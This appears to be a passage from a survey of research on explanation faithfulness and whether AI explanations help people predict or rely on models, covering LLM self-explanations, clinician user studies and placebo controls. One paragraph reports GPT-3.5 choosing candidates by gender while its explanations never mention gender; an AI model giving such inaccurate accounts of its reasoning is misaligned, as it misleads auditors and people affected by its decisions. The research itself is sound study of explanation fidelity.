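Results from language models would matter less if people reacted to explanations differently. Hong and Roth tested both models and people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026). Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to related yes-or-no questions, first without its explanation and then with it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The related questions came from seven methods, such as replacing a word with a similar one, adding a relevant fact or reversing an assumption.

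With explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. This is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38. On questions that reversed an assumption, they were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from guessing at random.

The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that people could apply directly to the new question. Explanations could also lead people to abandon a correct guess. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would also call police work dangerous.

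The language models appeared to benefit far more. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker predictor and 15 for the stronger one, averaged over explanations by three models. The volunteers had to guess every time, but these predictors could decline, and Hong and Roth counted accuracy over all questions. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the predictors guessing more often.

On the questions that people also answered, the language model's guesses matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about half for random guessing. Chen and colleagues had found better agreement, with GPT-4 matching people's judgements about as well as people matched one another. The participants in Chen's study had passed a qualifying test and followed strict rules about what an explanation implies, so they may have read explanations more like GPT-4 does.

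Changing how the related questions were written also changed the results. For the volunteers, the effect of explanations ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of six. A positive NSG from language-model predictors is therefore weak evidence that an explanation would help a person make the same predictions.

### Prediction, consistency and faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Even if this is true, an explanation that helps with prediction need not be faithful, because it may only be consistent with what the model does.

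Two reasons that always occur together imply the same answers, as income and postcode did in the bank's town. Mayne and colleagues deliberately avoid unrealistic records, such as an executive who earns less than $3,000 a month. This keeps the questions sensible, but a record like that would show whether a model responds to low pay or to a junior position.

An explanation can also score well while omitting an influence that the test rarely examines. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment by Matton and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It usually preferred the woman, even after the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, but none of its explanations over 100 trials attributed the choice to gender. Suppose such an explanation led to correct predictions on every related question except the 5% that changed the candidates' genders. Accuracy would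 be 95%, and with a baseline of 70%, NSG would be 83%. An auditor looking for discrimination would have to score the gender changes separately.

The small advantage of a model's own explanations is harder to attribute to consistency with common sense, because other models' explanations have that too. It suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about how that particular model weighs the facts. It is less clear whether the model produces this information by inspecting its own computation. A model that tends to give great weight to job tenure may do so in both its answer and its justification, without the justification drawing on the process that produced the answer.

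A stronger test would be to train a model on a planted rule that weighs the facts in an unusual way, then check whether its explanations describe the rule, much as Bastani and colleagues looked for a planted feature in their extracted trees. Common sense would not help the model guess such a rule, but the training could also teach it to describe the rule separately from applying it.

A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either. In one dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen arbitrarily because the question required an answer. If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but it gave the predictor no way to know what GPT-5.2 would choose next time. In other cases, the predictor lacks a fact it needs. An explanation that compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea may describe the model's method correctly, but to predict whether the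 model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor also needs the model's estimate of the bill's weight.

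## A study of sonographers and other tests of whether explanations help people

A clinician who reads an explanation usually wants to make a better decision, which is a different task from predicting what the model will output. Tomczyk and colleagues measured the two separately in a user study of bird classifiers. They counted a simulation as successful if the participant picked the species that the model had predicted, even when the model was wrong. They also recorded whether the participant had picked the true species.

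### Ten clinicians and 65 scans

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested whether explanations help clinicians estimate gestational age (how far a pregnancy has progressed). Sonographers normally measure structures such as the fetal head and compare the measurements with a growth chart. In this study they judged the age by eye from an ultrasound image of the head, which they are not trained to do.

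Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar each went through 65 images three times, with at least 24 hours between stages:

1. They estimated the age alone.
2. They also saw a model's estimate, a range of about two weeks.
3. They saw the same estimate together with an explanation.

The model was an adapted ProtoPNet, which classifies images by comparing them with prototypes. Its explanations showed parts of training images next to the parts of the new scan they resembled. Because 65 prototypes were too many to display, Nicolson and colleagues removed those with small weights. Four prototypes then covered 80% of the model's reasoning on average, up from 42%. The display was therefore fairly complete, although a match may still depend on parts of the scan outside the highlighted region.

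| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Answers within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

Seeing the model's estimate reduced participants' error by a third (p = 0.008). Adding explanations reduced it by another 1.4 days, which was not significant (p = 0.6). The model's error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying its estimate.

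The effect of explanations varied widely between participants. Six improved and four got worse, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. One of the two who improved most agreed with the model on 49% of scans in the second stage and 98% in the third. This participant wrote that seeing where the model looked had increased their trust. Another participant's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. The explanations had made this person lose interest in the model's predictions. In both cases, the explanations seem to have changed how closely participants followed a model that was more accurate than they were, not how well they read the scans.

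Participants who called the explanations helpful tended to improve (r = −0.74 between the rating and the change in error). But they gave this rating after the third stage, and nothing recorded earlier, such as experience, predicted who would benefit.

Confidence rose slightly with explanations (p = 0.014), but trust did not. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00 on a five-point scale, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.50 to 3.10. Neither change was significant. Over the whole study, participants became less comfortable using such models in their own practice (4.30 to 3.50, p = 0.046).

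### Appropriate reliance

Nicolson and colleagues distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. One measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − second estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

The score is 0 if people keep their first estimate and 1 if they adopt the model's. It averaged 0.65 when people saw only the model's estimate and 0.71 when they also saw explanations, again not a significant difference.

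More reliance is only better if the model deserves it. Nicolson and colleagues therefore ask two questions about each scan. Did the participant move closer to the model's estimate? And was the model closer to the truth than the participant's unaided estimate? Reliance is appropriate if the answers are both yes or both no. Suppose the true age is 200 days and the model's estimate is 208:

| First estimate | Later estimate | Result |
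|---|---|---|
| 220 | 212 | Appropriate reliance |
| 220 | 220 | Under-reliance |
| 203 | 206 | Over-reliance |

This definition avoids setting an arbitrary error limit below which a model counts as correct. Appropriate reliance was 65.8% with the model's estimate alone and 69.2% with explanations (p = 0.3). With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

These percentages need a baseline, which the study doesn't give. A participant who always moved towards the model would score the share of scans on which the model was closer to the truth than they were. Because the model was so much more accurate than the participants, that share could well exceed 69%. A participant who ignored the model would also move towards it on many scans by chance, because people rarely give exactly the same answer when they judge a scan again a day later.

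### What ten people and a fixed order can show

The published test treats the two stages as if different people had taken part. The individual changes allow a more sensitive test that compares each participant with themselves. The average improvement is 1.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so the explanations may have helped noticeably, done nothing or done slight harm. With this much variation, a study of ten people would reliably detect only an average change of about four days or more.

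The spread doesn't prove that explanations helped some people and harmed others, because a person's average error would vary somewhat between two attempts at the same scans. Nobody repeated the second stage to measure this variation. It is less likely to account for the largest changes, which came with large shifts in agreement, than for those of a day or less.

The fixed order is another problem, because everyone saw the explanations last, on their third pass through the scans. Practice could have produced the small improvement, or tiredness could have hidden a larger one. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that some participants may have become more confident because they had done the task before. If half the participants had repeated the second stage instead of seeing explanations, the study could have separated these effects from the effect of the explanations. The benefit of the model's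 estimate is less doubtful, because agreement with the model doubled when participants could see the estimate.

### Other studies with clinicians

Explanations did help in a larger study by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. Seventy-six dermatologists each judged 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles, first with a model's diagnosis and then with explanations as well. The explanations named features that dermatologists already use and marked them on the image. The model had learned these from dermatologists' annotations.

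Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), a gain of less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The dermatologists had again already seen the images without the explanations, so practice may account for some of the gain.

In most comparable studies, most of the benefit comes from the model's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

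*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* avoids order effects by using separate groups. Participants diagnosed genetic conditions from photographs of faces. One group saw the model's predictions and probabilities, and the other also saw heatmaps and scores for each region of the face. Participants found the support useful, especially when it matched their own reasoning, but it had little effect on their diagnoses.

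### Persuasion can raise accuracy

Even a clear improvement in accuracy doesn't show that people learned anything from an explanation. Suppose a model is right about 90% of patients in a yes-or-no diagnosis. A doctor who accepts 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones is correct in 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 60 = 69% of cases. An explanation that merely sounds convincing might raise both acceptance rates by ten points. The doctor would then be correct in 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77% of cases, without getting any better at spotting the model's mistakes.

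Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, made this less likely by choosing cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those shown highlighted words that explained the answer were right 88% of the time.

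Explanations did not significantly improve on the confidence score in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's preferred answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, accuracy rose by 5% when the model was wrong, perhaps because people could easily spot its mistakes on that task. Passages that one of the researchers picked by hand did no better than the automatic highlights. The researcher chose these passages to be convincing, and they did not describe the model's reasoning at all, so the result is only weak evidence about faithful explanations.

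A smaller recent experiment also found no benefit. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants answered after seeing a model's prediction and again after seeing an explanation. When the prediction was wrong, they were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the prediction was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. The uncertainty is wide enough that the explanations could have had a sizeable effect in either direction.

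### HIVE and the choice between four predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each to test whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed it. In the other, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and picked the correct one. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to use the explanations.

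The table shows results for photographs of birds. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image, and ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree.

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Correct choice out of four, when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |

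Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every explanation method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but no group judged predictions without explanations, so people might have believed just as many wrong predictions without that help. ProtoPNet's explanations carried some information, because participants believed right predictions about 20 points more often than wrong ones.

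Users most need help when the model is wrong, but in those cases participants using Grad-CAM picked the correct class only 26.4% of the time. Guessing among four predictions would give 25%.

Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the photograph. For ProtoTree, these ratings barely correlated with the network's similarity scores (0.06). *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that participants in HIVE were not shown those scores, although the networks rely on them. It also argues that people give unreliable answers when rating vague qualities on a fine scale.

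### Do better metric scores mean better human performance?

If fidelity scores predicted how much an explanation helps people, developers could skip most user studies. Early evidence was discouraging, but much of it was about other kinds of score. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people whether a classifier's labels were right. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence, and most groups also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

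| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Similar images helped people with everyday photographs but hindered them with dog breeds, possibly because lay people could not tell the breeds apart. Correlations between people's accuracy and three heatmap metrics ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. All three metrics measure how well a heatmap overlaps with a box that people drew around the object. This is closer to plausibility than to fidelity, so the weak correlations are not evidence against fidelity scores. The same applies to HIVE, which also used overlap metrics and found no meaningful relationship.

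Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used a fidelity metric in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people for three tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with a classifier's outputs and heatmaps, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. The new images had no heatmaps, so the explanations could not give away the answers.

One task used a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In the last round, participants who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted its outputs correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no explanations. That improvement is 57% of the largest possible one. On a task with leaves, participants given the best method's explanations were correct 86.3% of the time, compared with 78.6% without explanations. On photographs of red foxes and kit foxes, no method helped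 significantly.

Colin and colleagues compared these gains with the heatmaps' scores on a deletion test. Methods with better deletion scores were no more useful, and perhaps slightly less so. The comparison covers only six methods on three tasks. The test also used plain deletion, so unfamiliar inputs may have distorted the scores.

A more direct approach is to change an explanation's correctness and see whether people do worse. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI that classified curves by one known stretch of each curve. Each explanation highlighted a stretch that overlapped with the true one by 100, 85, 70 or 55%. Each of 200 participants saw one level of correctness, practised on 20 curves with feedback, and predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

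Participants predicted less accurately when the correctness of the explanations was 70% or 55% than when it was 100%. Accuracy did not drop further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Lower correctness mainly reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance.

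This is good evidence that large errors in an explanation matter to users. It also suggests that users may not notice when developers raise a fidelity score by a few points. The thresholds don't transfer to other metrics, because 85% overlap with a known region is not the same as 85% agreement with a model.

### Placebo explanations

An explanation may affect people just by being there, much as a pill with no active ingredient can. A placebo control replaces the explanation with something that looks similar but contains no information about the model's reasoning.

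Two of the image studies included such a control for people. Colin and colleagues used maps of visually striking regions, computed without the classifier. On the husky task, participants who had studied these maps scored 61.4% in the last round, close to the 62.9% without explanations, so the benefit of Grad-CAM came from its content. Nguyen and colleagues used heatmaps that highlighted the main object regardless of the classifier's prediction. Participants shown these heatmaps were 72.1% accurate on everyday photographs and 61.7% accurate on dogs, about the same as with Grad-CAM. There is no sign in that experiment that people gained anything from the classifier-specific part of the heatmap.

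Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues applied the idea to written explanations in *Quality Without Usefulness* (May 2026). Their judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, not people. The judges saw a forecast of a household's weekly electricity use, the inputs, the feature attributions and the forecasting model's usual accuracy. They then guessed which of four ranges the forecast's error fell in. In some cases they also saw a text explaining the forecast, and in others they saw a text written for a different week.

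| Text shown | Correct | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Explanation of this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation of another forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy are no larger than chance would produce. In another of the paper's experiments, judges who had the same information but no text scored 41.7%. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence, whatever the text says. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the placebo text's effect on confidence was borderline (p = 0.051).

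In the clearest result, judges recognised 30% of the forecasts from corrupted inputs as unreliable without explanations, but only 15% with them. With explanations, they also wrongly rejected fewer normal forecasts (1.7% instead of 5%), so the explanations made them more accepting in general.

People might respond differently. The judges could already read the attributions as numbers, so prose that restated them could add little, but a person who can't interpret the numbers might learn something from the prose. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* suggests that language models may also solve such tasks from their own knowledge.

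### Why faithful explanations may not help

**Complexity.** Colin and colleagues point out that a list of all of a network's parameters would be completely faithful but unusable. Simpler explanations are easier to follow but usually leave something out. BagNet shows that even a simple, exact explanation can be hard to read. It always predicts the class whose heatmap has the most evidence, so participants in HIVE only had to pick the strongest of four heatmaps. They identified the model's prediction 50.4% of the time when it was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues had already simplified other explanations. For ProtoTree, they showed only the last two of up to ten steps because the full version overwhelmed people in pilot studies.

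A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If it highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour mattered. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which may be why heatmaps failed with foxes. The sonographers had a similar difficulty, because they normally reason with measurements and landmarks, not overall resemblance. One thought that proof of the model's accuracy was enough explanation.

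An explanation can improve a decision only if it gives users information that the prediction and its confidence don't. Often this means helping them recognise a wrong prediction. But a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction can look sensible, and a user who doesn't know the subject can't tell that the reason is bad. The explanations of the corrupted forecasts described the attributions correctly, but the judges still became less suspicious.

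Unfaithful explanations can persuade people. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the unwarranted trust that convincing explanations can create, even when the advice is wrong. Baer and colleagues cite an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which deliberately incorrect explanations made people, particularly non-experts, worse at classifying birds. Such explanations could score highly in a study that measured only trust or satisfaction.

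### Explanations as evidence

These results have led some researchers to question whether fidelity deserves so much attention. They also matter for the EU AI Act, which requires human overseers of high-risk systems to be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools. Nicolson and colleagues object that this requirement assumes explanations improve oversight, when they may make some users perform worse.

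The main reply is that explanations have purposes other than helping people make decisions. An auditor who asks whether a bank's model relies on postcodes needs a true answer, and so does an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused a loan. An explanation that misrepresents the model gives them a false answer, however clear and persuasive it is. Fidelity is therefore necessary in these cases, even if it doesn't make anyone's diagnoses more accurate.

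Several of the obstacles also matter less in an audit. An auditor can spend days on a complex explanation, whereas a sonographer has seconds. The auditor is studying the model itself, so the explanation doesn't have to add anything to a medical or financial judgement. Of these experiments, the husky task is the closest to an audit, because participants had to find out what a biased classifier was using. It is also the task where explanations helped most.

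An auditor needs to find out what rule a model follows, and people can predict a model's answers without knowing it. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the AI's answers accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. An auditor who did the same would pass a test of prediction but report a rule that the model never followed.
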